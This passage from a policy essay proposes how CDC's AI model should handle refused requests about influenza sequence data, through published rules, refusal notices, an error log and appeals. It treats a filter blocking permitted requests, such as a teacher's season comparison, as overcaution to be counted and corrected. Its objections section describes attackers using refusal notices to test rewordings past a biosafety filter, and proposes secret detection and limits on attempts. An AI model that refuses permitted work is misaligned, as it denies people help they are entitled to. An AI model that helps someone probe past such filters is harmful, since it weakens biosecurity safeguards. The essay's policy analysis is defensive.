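The first part follows from open data law. The second is a choice about service, and the virologists can explain why it adds little risk. The third needs the expert board's advice. CDC can't cite a FOIA exemption for the third part, but it can explain that skilled help would be dangerous.

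If a schoolteacher asks for a comparison of two seasons and the vendor's filter blocks it, the teacher gets a notice that the filter stopped an answer CDC's rules allow, with links to the file and the appeal form. A virologist then sends the teacher a short comparison and records the refusal as an error. If the log contains 40 such errors in a month, CDC can take them to the vendor, and anyone can see whether the number falls.

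Someone who asks for the laboratory plan gets a notice naming the third part of the rule, with the same link to the sequences. If offering the link makes officials uncomfortable, they should reconsider whether the dataset should be public, because hiding the link wouldn't protect the data.

The procedure would also make political interference harder to hide. An appointee who wanted the assistant to stop discussing a bad influenza season would have to publish a rule with a reason or risk an unexplained jump in logged refusals. The appointee could order staff to stop keeping the log, but people would notice that too. OMB could start the procedure with a memorandum, perhaps in the America.gov guidance due by 28 December. Since a later memorandum could cancel it just as easily, Congress should eventually put at least the notice and the log into law.

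### Whether published rules help people evade them

One objection is that a would-be attacker could learn from a published rule what the assistant won't do, and could use the notice after each refusal to test different wording. A rule that listed especially dangerous records would also draw attention to them.

These drawbacks are real, but most come from publishing too much detail. CDC can announce that its assistant won't write certain kinds of laboratory plans and still keep secret how a filter detects them. It can define the restriction by type of help, so the rule doesn't rank the records. If the vendor needs a more specific list, the expert board could review it in private, and the public rule could disclose that the list exists. Vendors already publish the broad categories of biological help that their models decline, so an attacker would learn almost nothing new from a rule at that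 level of detail.

The notices are harder to defend because they give an attacker slightly more feedback than a vague error message. But an attacker can usually tell that a request has failed without a notice, and a filter that works only while nobody knows its purpose is weak protection against a determined person. CDC could use the same brief notice for every refusal under the third part of the rule and limit repeated attempts. For the influenza comparison, there is nothing to evade, and the teacher needs the explanation.
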